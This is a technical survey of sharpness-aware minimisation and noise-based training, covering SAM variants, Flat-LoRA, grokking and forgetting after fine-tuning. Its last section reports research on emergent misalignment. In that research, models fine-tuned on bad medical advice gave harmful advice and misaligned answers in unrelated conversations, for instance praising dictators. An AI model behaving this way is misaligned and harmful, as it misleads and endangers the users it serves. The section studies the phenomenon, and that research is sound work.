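Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020. It replaces the training loss with the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

Of two equally low minima, this objective favours the flatter one.

Searching for the true worst point would take too long, so SAM estimates it from the slope. Each training step has four parts:

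1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights $w$ on a batch of examples.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ straight uphill, to $w + \rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to $w$ and take an ordinary training step there, using the second gradient.

For a small radius, the loss at the uphill point is about $L(w) + \rho\|g\|$, so SAM roughly adds a penalty for steep slopes. Training rarely settles exactly at a minimum, and the slope is steep even a short distance from a sharp one. In the earlier example with two parabolas, the slope at $w = 2.1$ is 0.1 on the flat one and 10 on the sharp one. But SAM needs two gradients per step, and the second can't start until the first is finished, so training takes about twice as long.

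Random weight perturbation minimises the average loss under noise instead:

$$\min_w \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\,L(w+\epsilon).$$

At each step, the method adds fresh random noise to the weights, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This requires only one gradient computation per step, and it trains the network on almost exactly what a perturbation test measures.

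Random noise has to be much larger than a worst-case step, so it can stop training from converging. Li and colleagues therefore mixed the noisy loss with the ordinary loss. Like SAM, this takes two gradients, but two processors can compute them at the same time, even on different batches. A 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet reached 76.8% accuracy with random noise alone, 77.2% with SAM and 77.8% with the mixed loss. Using past gradients to shape the noise raised the mixed-loss accuracy to 78.0%.

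### Noise tolerance without better accuracy

SAM became popular in the early 2020s because it improved the accuracy of image classifiers. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) compared SAM with random noise as a way to prepare networks for the weight errors of analogue chips. They trained an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-100 and measured its test accuracy with and without noise in the weights. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter.

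| Training method | No test noise | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3% | 77.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Random noise, 0.02 | 78.9% | 77.6% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| Random noise, 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| Random noise, 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.2$ | 81.2% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 53.6% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.8$ | 72.3% | 71.0% | 50.9% | 19.0% |

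Training with random noise made the network far more tolerant of noise but slightly less accurate without it. The network trained with the most noise would rank well above the ordinary one in a perturbation test at a noise level of 0.05, although the ordinary one is two points more accurate on new images. During ordinary training, test accuracy without noise rose until the end, while accuracy under noise peaked earlier and then fell.

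SAM improved both kinds of accuracy when its radius was small but harmed both when it was large. Jacobson and colleagues found that strong uphill steps quickly drive the weights into a flat region where the gradients are small, so learning stalls before the loss is low. Increasing the perturbation gradually during training reduced the problem. At a test noise of 0.07, this gradual increase raised the best accuracy from 53.6% to 60.2% for SAM and from 61.4% to 65.3% for random noise.

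Chen and colleagues found that training language models under Gaussian noise readily widens the basin. They wanted a wide basin mainly to protect a model's abilities during later fine-tuning, rather than to improve its performance on new data.

### Why SAM does worse in language-model pre-training

Developers usually pre-train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and includes weight decay. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* that adding SAM to AdamW made the validation loss slightly worse, despite doubling the computation per step. With SAM, the loss was lowest at the smallest radius they tried and rose quickly at larger radii, which suggests that the best radius was zero.

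To find out why, they split SAM's effect on sharpness into two parts. The gradient of the loss is a product of two factors:

$$g = J(w)^\top e(w).$$

The matrix $J$ describes how much each logit (the raw score of a possible next token) changes with each weight. The vector $e$ contains the errors, which are the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones (1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest). SAM can reduce sharpness by changing how the errors respond to the logits or how the logits respond to the weights. Singh and colleagues call these the logit path and the functional path.

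Training can reduce curvature through the logit path by making the model very confident, as the earlier example with $p(1-p)$ showed. Curvature shrinks even when the model is confidently wrong, so the loss can become flatter without the model learning anything useful.

Singh and colleagues measured the logit path and the functional path while training transformers with AdamW. The two were similar in size for most of training in image classifiers, but the logit path accounted for nearly all of the effect in language models. The two paths also tended to work against each other, so following the logit path could make the functional path sharper.

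Their repair, Functional-SAM, takes the same uphill step but uses the new point only for the first factor:

$$\text{SAM: } J(w+\epsilon)^\top e(w+\epsilon), \qquad \text{Functional-SAM: } J(w+\epsilon)^\top e(w).$$

The errors come from the original weights, which removes the logit path. A second change, called preconditioning, scales each weight's uphill step the way AdamW scales its own steps. The table shows validation loss on C4, a large collection of web text, when the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size.

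| Parameters, excluding embeddings | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | Failed | Failed | 2.61 |

The two failures were numerical breakdowns. In shorter runs at the largest size, Singh and colleagues prevented such breakdowns by increasing the radius gradually. SAM then only matched AdamW, at 3.08, while the full repair reached 3.05.

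Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are small but probably real, since repeated runs differed only in about the fourth decimal place. A drop of 0.02 lowers perplexity by about 2%. But every method ran for the same number of steps, so the SAM variants used about twice as much compute as AdamW. Training longer with AdamW might be a better use of the extra compute. In other runs that trained the 23.9-million-parameter model on more text, AdamW alone reached a loss of 3.57, a larger improvement than the repair achieved.

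The curvature measurements show that ranking language models by flatness can be misleading. In the 117.9-million-parameter model, SAM gave the lowest Hessian trace of the four methods (2,236, compared with 3,299 for AdamW) and the lowest top eigenvalue, but the highest validation loss. The repaired method had the lowest loss, with a trace of 2,791. A perturbation test with small absolute noise tracks the trace, so it would probably have ranked the SAM model first.

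These models saw each passage only once, so little generalisation gap could develop. The repair must have helped mainly by making training more effective, a benefit that the usual arguments for flat minima don't cover. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, also found that SAM gave a pre-training loss similar to or worse than AdamW's, although they judged SAM mainly by how much the models forgot later.

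### Flat low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times, so overfitting is a greater risk than in pre-training. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which adds the product of two thin trained matrices, $B$ and $A$, to each fixed weight matrix $W$. A solution can look flat under perturbations of $A$ and $B$ alone but be sharp in other directions of the full weight matrix.

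Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Flat-LoRA*, therefore trained the thin matrices while adding noise to the full matrix:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,L(W+BA+\epsilon).$$

The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the root-mean-square weight in its row. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the value used for language models, the norm of the noise in each row is about 5% of the row's norm. Mean-scaled noise of about 6% would be equally large if the weights were Gaussian. To save memory, the method stores only a random seed and the norm of each row, and recreates the noise from them.

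They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples, with these results:

| | LoRA | Flat-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Memory | 23.49 GB | 23.61 GB |
| Training time | 7 h 22 min | 7 h 33 min |

Flat-LoRA also did slightly better than training all the weights without noise, which gave 59.4%. Its improvement over LoRA is several times the variation between repeated runs, which was about half a point. The three-point improvement on HumanEval after training on code is less certain, because that benchmark is small. On five language-understanding tasks with the smaller model T5-Base, the average rose by only about half a point. Most of that improvement came from small datasets, which fits the idea that the noise reduces overfitting.

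The researchers also compared random noise with SAM on two of those tasks, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing).

| Training method | What it perturbs | CoLA | MRPC | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Nothing | 82.9% | 88.6% | 1 |
| LoRA with SAM | $A$ and $B$ | 83.3% | 89.0% | 2 |
| LoRA with SAM | Full matrix | 83.7% | 89.3% | 2 |
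| Flat-LoRA | $A$ and $B$ | 83.2% | 88.8% | 1 |
| Flat-LoRA | Full matrix | 83.6% | 89.6% | 1 |

Perturbing the full matrix did better with both methods, but the differences were close to the variation between runs. Random noise did about as well as SAM and took half as long, so its disadvantage in image classification may matter less in fine-tuning.

Flat-LoRA also helped when the test data came from a different distribution. An image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 was tested on corrupted versions of the images, and the advantage over LoRA grew from 1.4 points at the mildest level of corruption to 3.6 at the most severe.

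*EFlat-LoRA* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces the computation SAM needs. It uses the gradients of $A$ and $B$ to estimate which direction of change to the full matrix would increase the loss most, then finds a change to $B$ that has nearly the same effect. It keeps a running average of past perturbations, so each step needs only one gradient. On language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-large, it scored 1.0 point higher than LoRA on average and 0.5 points higher than training all the weights.

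*Flat-RLVR* (2026) also applies SAM to reinforcement learning, where language models learn to reason from problems with checkable answers. As a side effect, this training makes a model concentrate its probability on a narrower set of answers, and the paper reports that SAM counteracts this.

These gains make flatness-seeking methods useful, but they don't show why the methods work. Adding noise during training can reduce overfitting in ways that have little to do with the shape of the final minimum. Separating the effect of flatness from these other effects requires cases where flat minima generalise poorly or sharp minima generalise well.

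### When the flattest solutions memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found such cases in two-layer networks. Each input was a string of 30 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the first two. They trained the networks on 100 of the roughly one billion possible strings and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. They used SAM with one example per batch because earlier theory shows that this version tends to find solutions with a small trace.

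Small changes to the network changed the outcome:

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Biases make memorisation possible because they set a threshold for each hidden unit. A network can give every training string its own unit, with a threshold so high that only that string activates it. The network then outputs the right answer on all 100 training strings and zero on everything else. Wen and colleagues proved that no solution that fits the training data has a smaller trace. But another solution, with only four active units, has the same trace and computes the rule perfectly, so flatness doesn't distinguish the solution that generalises from the one that memorises.

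In the network with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution did much worse on new strings. With simplified layer normalisation, which resembles the normalisation steps in a transformer, the flattest solutions again included both memorising and generalising ones, but this time SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to that solution, and Wen and colleagues don't know what. So when SAM improves generalisation, that alone doesn't show that flatness is the cause.

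### SAM and weight decay in grokking

Grokking can be used to test this in transformers, because the network first memorises its training data and learns the general rule much later, if at all. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, argued that a network must reach a flat region before it can generalise. They based this partly on experiments where pushing training towards sharper solutions delayed generalisation.

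Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether pushing training towards flatter solutions would trigger generalisation. Small transformers learned to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by that number. They trained on 30% of the possible pairs, or about 1,900 for 113. Harwani used SAM, weight decay, both or neither, with five random starts for each setting and nine SAM radii. A run counted as successful if accuracy passed 99% on both the training and held-out pairs.

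The table shows results for two-layer transformers adding modulo 113. The last column gives the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Successful runs | Average held-out accuracy | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | 31% | 7.0 |
| SAM alone, $\rho = 0.75$ | 0 of 5 | 33% | 0.00015 |
| Weight decay alone | 5 of 5 | 88% | 59,100 |
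| Both, $\rho = 0.75$ | 5 of 5 | 99.9% | 1.5 |

SAM alone failed in all 180 runs across both tasks, both model sizes and every radius. Weight decay alone succeeded in every setting except one, two-layer transformers adding modulo 97, where four of five runs succeeded. Low curvature was not enough to make these networks generalise.

The contrast in curvature is less extreme than it appears in the table. All five runs with weight decay passed 99% accuracy at some point, but their average was only 88%, so some had apparently become less accurate by the end of training. This instability may partly explain their very high curvature. One-layer transformers give a cleaner comparison because, with weight decay, they stayed at nearly 100% accuracy on addition modulo 113. Their largest eigenvalue was 0.055, about 25 times that of the networks trained with neither method, so they were still sharper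 than networks that had only memorised.

The networks' confidence in their predictions may explain part of the remaining difference. Without weight decay, a network that has memorised every training pair can keep enlarging its logits, which pushes the loss curvature towards zero. Harwani raises this objection to Han and colleagues' measure of flatness, but it also applies to Hessian eigenvalues. SAM could have flattened these networks by the same shortcut that Singh and colleagues found in language models. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about networks that are flat for other reasons.

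SAM helped once weight decay was present. In one-layer transformers adding modulo 97, the best radius reduced the average time to success from about 11,200 epochs to 2,800. In two-layer transformers, the best speed-ups were 2.0 and 1.6 times, and one small radius slowed learning slightly. Since each SAM step needs two gradients, a twofold speed-up in epochs saves no computation. SAM also seems to have made success more lasting in the two-layer models, where held-out accuracy was close to 100% at most radii.

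The speed-up doesn't seem to come from a flatter final solution. In one-layer transformers, the fastest combination of SAM and weight decay reached a sharper solution than weight decay alone on both tasks. Harwani suggests that SAM instead makes it harder for training to stay in memorising solutions, and supports this with a simplified network for the same kind of task that Wen and colleagues used.

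In that network, a memorising solution has one hidden unit per training example, while a generalising one has a few units that many examples share. With 30 inputs, 100 training examples and one natural choice of scale, both have a trace of 32, so they are equally flat by that measure. But the squared norm of the weights is 87,200 for the memorising solution and 16 for the simplest generalising one, so weight decay favours the generalising solution.

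SAM lowers the curvature at which training becomes unstable. In Harwani's approximation, it behaves as if a curvature of $\lambda$ were $\lambda(1+\gamma\lambda)$, where $\gamma$ grows with the radius. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent is stable at minima with a curvature of up to 20, but if $\gamma$ is 0.05, the limit for SAM is about 12.4. SAM would therefore leave a memorising solution with a curvature of 15, while gradient descent could stay there. In this model, weight decay first has to shrink the weights until the memorising solution's curvature lies between the two limits, which would explain why SAM alone doesn't trigger grokking.

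This toy task, modular addition, shows that low curvature doesn't guarantee generalisation in a transformer, but it doesn't show how often large language models have low curvature and still generalise poorly. Modular addition has one exact rule, and these networks passed over the same small training set thousands of times, unlike a language model in pre-training. Harwani also trained image classifiers and small language models on more realistic tasks, where SAM again sped up learning when combined with weight decay. Those experiments didn't separate the effect of flatness from other influences on generalisation.

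## Flatness and resistance to later changes of the weights

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights, and so does quantisation, which rounds them to save memory. A perturbation test also changes the weights, so it should predict the effects of these later changes better than it predicts performance on new data. The main complication is that fine-tuning, unlike random noise, moves the weights in a particular direction.

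A fine-tuned model often gets worse at what it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. They usually measure it as the rise in loss on the kind of text used in pre-training. Watts and colleagues approximate it for a small change $\Delta$ in the weights as

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa(\Delta), \qquad \kappa(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2},$$

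where $\kappa(\Delta)$ is the curvature of the pre-training loss in the direction of the change. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the surface curves that way. For random noise, $\kappa$ averages the trace of the Hessian divided by the number of weights. A perturbation test can predict forgetting only if models with low average curvature also have low curvature in the directions that fine-tuning takes.

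Quantisation is more like random noise. Suppose a matrix's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, and a 4-bit format has 16 evenly spaced values from −0.06 to 0.06. The values are 0.008 apart, so rounding moves most weights by up to 0.004, and the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.0023. That is about the size of 14% mean-scaled noise. Real formats space their values less evenly, so this is only a rough guide.

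### Longer pre-training can make models more fragile

Developers often train small models on far more text than makes the best use of training compute, because small models are cheap to run. The usual estimate of the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but Llama-3-8B had nearly 1,900. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that this extra training can make a model more sensitive to later changes to its weights.

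They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each model had its own full training run, with the learning rate falling to zero. They then added noise scaled to the initialisation to the weights and measured perplexity on web text. At any fixed noise level, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens.

With more training, the models kept improving when tested without noise, but they also became more sensitive to it. Their perplexity with noise therefore fell at first, while the improvement outweighed the extra sensitivity, and then rose. It began to rise sooner when the noise was larger.

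Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-million-parameter models on six datasets covering mathematics, code, question answering and classification. At a fixed learning rate, models with more pre-training lost more of their pre-training performance. At high learning rates, models pre-trained beyond a certain point sometimes also did worse on the fine-tuning task.

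Developers normally tune the learning rate for each model, which could avoid the problem. Springer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the rate that worked best for each fine-tuning task. Very long pre-training still raised web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on four of the six datasets, and it worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself for two. A lower learning rate can reduce forgetting, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

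They explain the sensitivity with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $a$ lowers the squared error by $a^2$. It also makes the weights larger, which amplifies the effect of noise. If each weight matrix has $d$ rows and columns and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, this adds $2d\sigma^2a$ to the expected loss in the simplest case. The net change is

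$$(2d\sigma^2 - a)\,a.$$

With $d = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the noisy network's loss by 15, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, so further training raises the noisy network's loss even though the loss without noise still falls.

Springer and colleagues also found the effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They took copies saved at different points in its training and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was the best. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks, roughly matching a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The copies came from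 a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of training.

The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This may be because the larger model was trained on far fewer tokens for its size. OLMo-1B began to show the effect at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while OLMo-7B had only about 430 per parameter. If the turning point depended only on this ratio, a model with seven billion parameters would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Larger models may also be more robust for other reasons.

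### Does the basin widen or narrow during training?

Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters on web text and found that its basin gradually widened. They suggested that continuing to train a model after its loss has levelled off might protect it during later fine-tuning, but Springer and colleagues' results suggest that the extra training would make it more vulnerable.

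A difference in metrics can't explain why the two groups disagree. Chen and colleagues tested chat models with right-or-wrong scores, which can stay level while the loss rises, but they measured loss in the GPT-2 experiment. Springer and colleagues' use of perplexity doesn't exaggerate their result either. Suppose noise raises one model's perplexity from 30 to 33 and a better-trained model's from 25 to 28. Both rise by 3, but the loss rises by 0.095 in the first model and 0.113 in the second. If the rise in perplexity grows during training, the rise in loss must grow even faster.

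The units of noise also seem unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. Chen and colleagues used absolute noise, while Springer and colleagues scaled theirs to the initial weights. Most of GPT-2's matrices start with the same standard deviation, 0.02, so the two scales are nearly equivalent for that model. Neither scale corrects for any growth of the weights during training, and such growth can make a model seem more robust. This could have contributed to the widening that Chen and colleagues saw, but Springer and colleagues found growing sensitivity despite the same bias.

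The learning rate probably matters more. High learning rates push the weights out of steep valleys, and as the rate falls, training can settle in steeper ones. In a workshop version of their study, Watts and colleagues compared a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, with a schedule that keeps it high until a short final decay. The models that spent longer at a high rate forgot less and tolerated noise better. In the full study, shortening the final decay from 20% to 5% of training reduced forgetting, even though 20% gave the lowest pre-training loss.

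This may explain part of Springer and colleagues' result. They used a cosine schedule, so a run of 128 billion tokens spent 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as a run of 4 billion. But it doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues saw the basin widen during a single run, where a falling learning rate should have narrowed it towards the end.

Model size is also unlikely to be the cause, since Watts and colleagues saw sensitivity grow during ordinary training in models with up to 150 million parameters. The amount of training is a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues trained for about 160 tokens per parameter, while Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-parameter models for between 130 and 4,300. A basin could widen early in training and narrow later, in which case each group would have seen mainly one of these phases. Testing this would require fully trained models at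 many token budgets, starting well below 100 tokens per parameter.

For long training, the evidence favours Springer and colleagues. They compared separate, complete runs at several model sizes and found the same trend with noise and fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues' evidence is a plot of one run. They also trained a version of GPT-2 to tolerate noise, and they don't specify which version the plot shows. If it shows the noise-trained version, we would expect the basin to widen. Watts and colleagues' agreement with Springer and colleagues is not fully independent, because the two papers share three authors.

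Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both further on the same data in the same order. They then measured how much the loss rose along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A large rise means the copies ended up in different basins. Pre-trained networks were far less likely than untrained ones to separate, but in some cases more pre-training made language models less stable. The test measures whether fine-tuning takes both copies to the same basin, so it supports Springer and colleagues only indirectly.

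### A language model trained under noise

Chen and colleagues' noise-trained GPT-2 is a more direct test of whether a wider basin reduces forgetting. They trained it with random weight perturbation, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. After 300,000 steps, its loss on web text was 2.97, compared with 2.94 for a model trained normally with AdamW.

They then fine-tuned both models on the Alpaca instructions, without noise. The loss on web text rose by 0.40 in the noise-trained model and 0.55 in the ordinary one, so noise training reduced forgetting by about a quarter. In a shorter comparison, the noise-trained model learned the instructions almost as fast as the ordinary one. The noise-trained model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the ordinary model. Most other benchmark scores changed little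 or improved in both models.

The shorter, 40,000-step comparison also included SAM and continuous dropout, which adds noise to the signals between layers. The table shows each model's loss on web text with its original weights, with noise of 0.02, and at a fixed distance along the path of fine-tuning on three datasets.

| Pre-training method | Original weights | Noise of 0.02 | Fine-tuning on web text (C4) | Fine-tuning on mathematics | Fine-tuning on code |
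|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.13 | 5.99 | 7.00 |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 3.06 | 3.47 | 7.67 | 6.85 | 7.25 |
| SAM, $\rho = 1$ | 3.08 | 3.32 | 4.47 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Dropout, 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 8.89 | 9.04 | 9.71 |
| Dropout, 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.30 | 6.64 | 5.21 | 6.32 |
| Weight noise, 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.19 | 4.55 | 3.56 | 3.71 |

The noise-trained model fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that greater tolerance of noise consistently means less forgetting, but some of the other models don't. Noise raised the loss by 0.19 in the model trained with dropout of 0.1, compared with 0.63 in the AdamW model, but the dropout model forgot the most on all three datasets. SAM with the smaller radius also tolerated noise better than AdamW. It forgot more than AdamW at this distance, but less at a quarter of the distance.

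They also argue that random noise sets an upper limit on the harm from benign fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. The results in the table contradict this at equal distances. Noise of 0.02 moves the 127 million weights a total distance of about 225, while fine-tuning moved them only about 2.25, a hundredth as far, and did more damage to every model. If the loss surface were quadratic, its curvature along these fine-tuning directions would have to be more than ten thousand times the average.

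This explains how two models can rank in opposite orders under noise and after fine-tuning. Dropout of 0.1 apparently lowered the average curvature but not the curvature in the few steep directions that fine-tuning followed.

### Sharpness-aware pre-training

SAM slightly worsened or barely changed pre-training loss in earlier comparisons, but it may still be worthwhile if models trained with it forget less later. Watts and colleagues tested this on models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, trained on 4 to 192 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each model at many learning rates on five datasets. Because a model can avoid forgetting by learning very little, they compared forgetting between runs that had learned the new task equally well.

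The models trained with SAM forgot less. In models with 60 million parameters pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW. The difference was smallest on Tülu-3, an instruction dataset that probably resembles the pre-training text more closely. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pre-training, as one would expect if long training with AdamW makes models sensitive.

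Watts and colleagues found that SAM led to less forgetting than AdamW even when the models had the same pre-training loss. They matched the loss to check whether SAM models forget less only because SAM learns more slowly, which would have the same effect as stopping AdamW early. On several datasets, AdamW models began to forget more once their pre-training loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models showed no such turning point in the range tested.

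SAM also reduced the damage from rounding the weights. After 24 billion tokens of pre-training, 4-bit quantisation raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. At the largest budgets, the rise with SAM was a third to a half of that with AdamW. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights also raised the loss less with SAM than with AdamW.

Raising the peak learning rate had similar benefits and added no computation. Models trained at ten times the rate that gave the lowest pre-training loss finished pre-training with a higher loss, but they degraded less when quantised and forgot less during fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues kept most of SAM's benefit by using it only in the last 10% of training, while the learning rate was falling. This adds about 10% to the total computation, compared with 100% when SAM is used throughout.

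Watts and colleagues then tried this shorter use of SAM on OLMo-2-1B, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the developers' standard method. Before fine-tuning or quantisation, the SAM version averaged 42.9 across a set of benchmarks and the standard version 43.2. The SAM version's score then fell 31% less than the standard version's after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less after fine-tuning on another and 35% less after fine-tuning on Tülu-3. It also fell 40% less after 4-bit quantisation. SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on the fourth dataset, which was about music, and they don't know why.

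To test whether flatness was responsible, they measured the curvature $\kappa(\Delta)$ along the path of fine-tuning on code. Curvature rose with more pre-training, but more slowly under SAM, and was lower in models trained at higher peak learning rates. They conclude that SAM reduces forgetting because it makes the loss surface flatter in this direction, not simply because fine-tuning moves SAM models a shorter distance.

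The quadratic formula usually predicted more forgetting than Watts and colleagues observed, and the error grew with the amount of pre-training. Curvature therefore helps to explain which models forget less, but it doesn't accurately predict how much they forget. Even so, the study provides stronger evidence for a benefit of flatness than most studies of generalisation do, because Watts and colleagues changed the sharpness in several ways, and each change reduced both the curvature along the fine-tuning path and the forgetting.

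### Muon, AdamW and the margin between tokens

The choice of training algorithm can also affect forgetting. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* compares AdamW with Muon, a newer algorithm that changes a weight matrix by the same amount in every direction at each step. The researchers trained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million parameters and ran about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon reached a lower pre-training loss than AdamW at every budget tested.

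The Muon models gave the better combination of learning and forgetting when pre-trained on little data, but the AdamW models did better with more. On a set of mathematics questions, the ranking reversed at about 320 tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters but at only 10 for models with 600 million. Most released models are trained on far more than 10 tokens per parameter, so if the trend continues at larger sizes, developers who choose Muon for its lower pre-training loss may end up with worse fine-tuned models.

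To explain the reversal, the researchers used the ratio that correlated with noise tolerance at 0.83 across 72 pre-trained models. They call it the margin-to-spread ratio. If $z$ stands for the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, the ratio is

$$\frac{z_{\text{correct}} - \mathrm{mean}(z_{\text{wrong}})}{\mathrm{sd}(z_{\text{wrong}})}.$$

If the correct token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the correct token is 4 standard deviations above that average, so the ratio is 4. Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change it. Greater confidence alone therefore can't raise a model's ratio, though it can make the loss surface look flatter.

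With little training data, Muon models had the higher ratio, and with a lot of data AdamW models did. The researchers found a similar trend in a simple memory that stores facts in one square matrix, with ordinary gradient descent in place of AdamW. Let $\gamma$ be the number of facts divided by the width of the matrix. After one training step with many facts, gradient descent's margin-to-spread ratio divided by Muon's is approximately

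$$\frac{3\pi}{8}\left(1-\frac{9}{10\gamma}\right).$$

This expression passes 1 at a $\gamma$ of about 6 and approaches 1.18 as the number of facts grows. In simulations with 10,000 steps, Muon again had the higher ratio for small $\gamma$ and gradient descent for large $\gamma$. The optimizer that tolerated noise better also changed from Muon to gradient descent as $\gamma$ increased.

However, a perturbation test on the language models did not reproduce the reversal. With norm-matched noise of 2%, the loss rose less in AdamW models than in Muon models at every budget, including those where Muon models did better after fine-tuning. A strong correlation across 72 models can still fail to hold for a particular comparison like this one.

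The reversal does appear in the total loss after noise. As the amount of data grows, Muon's initial lead shrinks and its loss rises more under noise than AdamW's, so AdamW eventually comes out ahead. But if noise raises a Muon model's loss from 3.00 to 3.10 and an AdamW model's from 3.10 to 3.15, the AdamW model is more tolerant of noise and still has the higher loss. Someone choosing a model to fine-tune therefore needs to consider the final loss as well as the rise.

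### General and narrow misalignment

Tolerance of noise can also make an undesirable behaviour more stable. When developers fine-tune a chat model on harmful examples of one kind, such as insecure code, it may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by praising dictators. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why a model learns to behave badly in general when a narrower change would also fit the training examples.

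A model fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't reliably confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The misalignment still spread when only a sixth of the examples were bad.

Adding a penalty to the training loss produced a model that misbehaved only in medicine. The penalty used the KL divergence to measure how far the model's answers on other subjects had moved from those of the original chat model. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the narrow solution exists, but ordinary fine-tuning did not reach it.

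Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions with a perturbation test. They had trained only a small addition to the model, either LoRA matrices or a single vector added to the signals in one layer. They replaced each trained vector or matrix $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is random and perpendicular to $x$. If $y$ is as long as $x$, the result also has that length, so the test changes only the direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, 80% of the original $x$ remains. They measured the loss on the bad medical advice, and noise raised it faster for the narrow solution in every type of addition they tested.

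When training continued from the narrow solution without the penalty, the model became generally misaligned. This doesn't prove that stability caused the change, because the general solution also had a lower loss on the medical examples and reached it with a smaller change to the model. Training would therefore tend to move towards the general solution even if the two solutions were equally flat.

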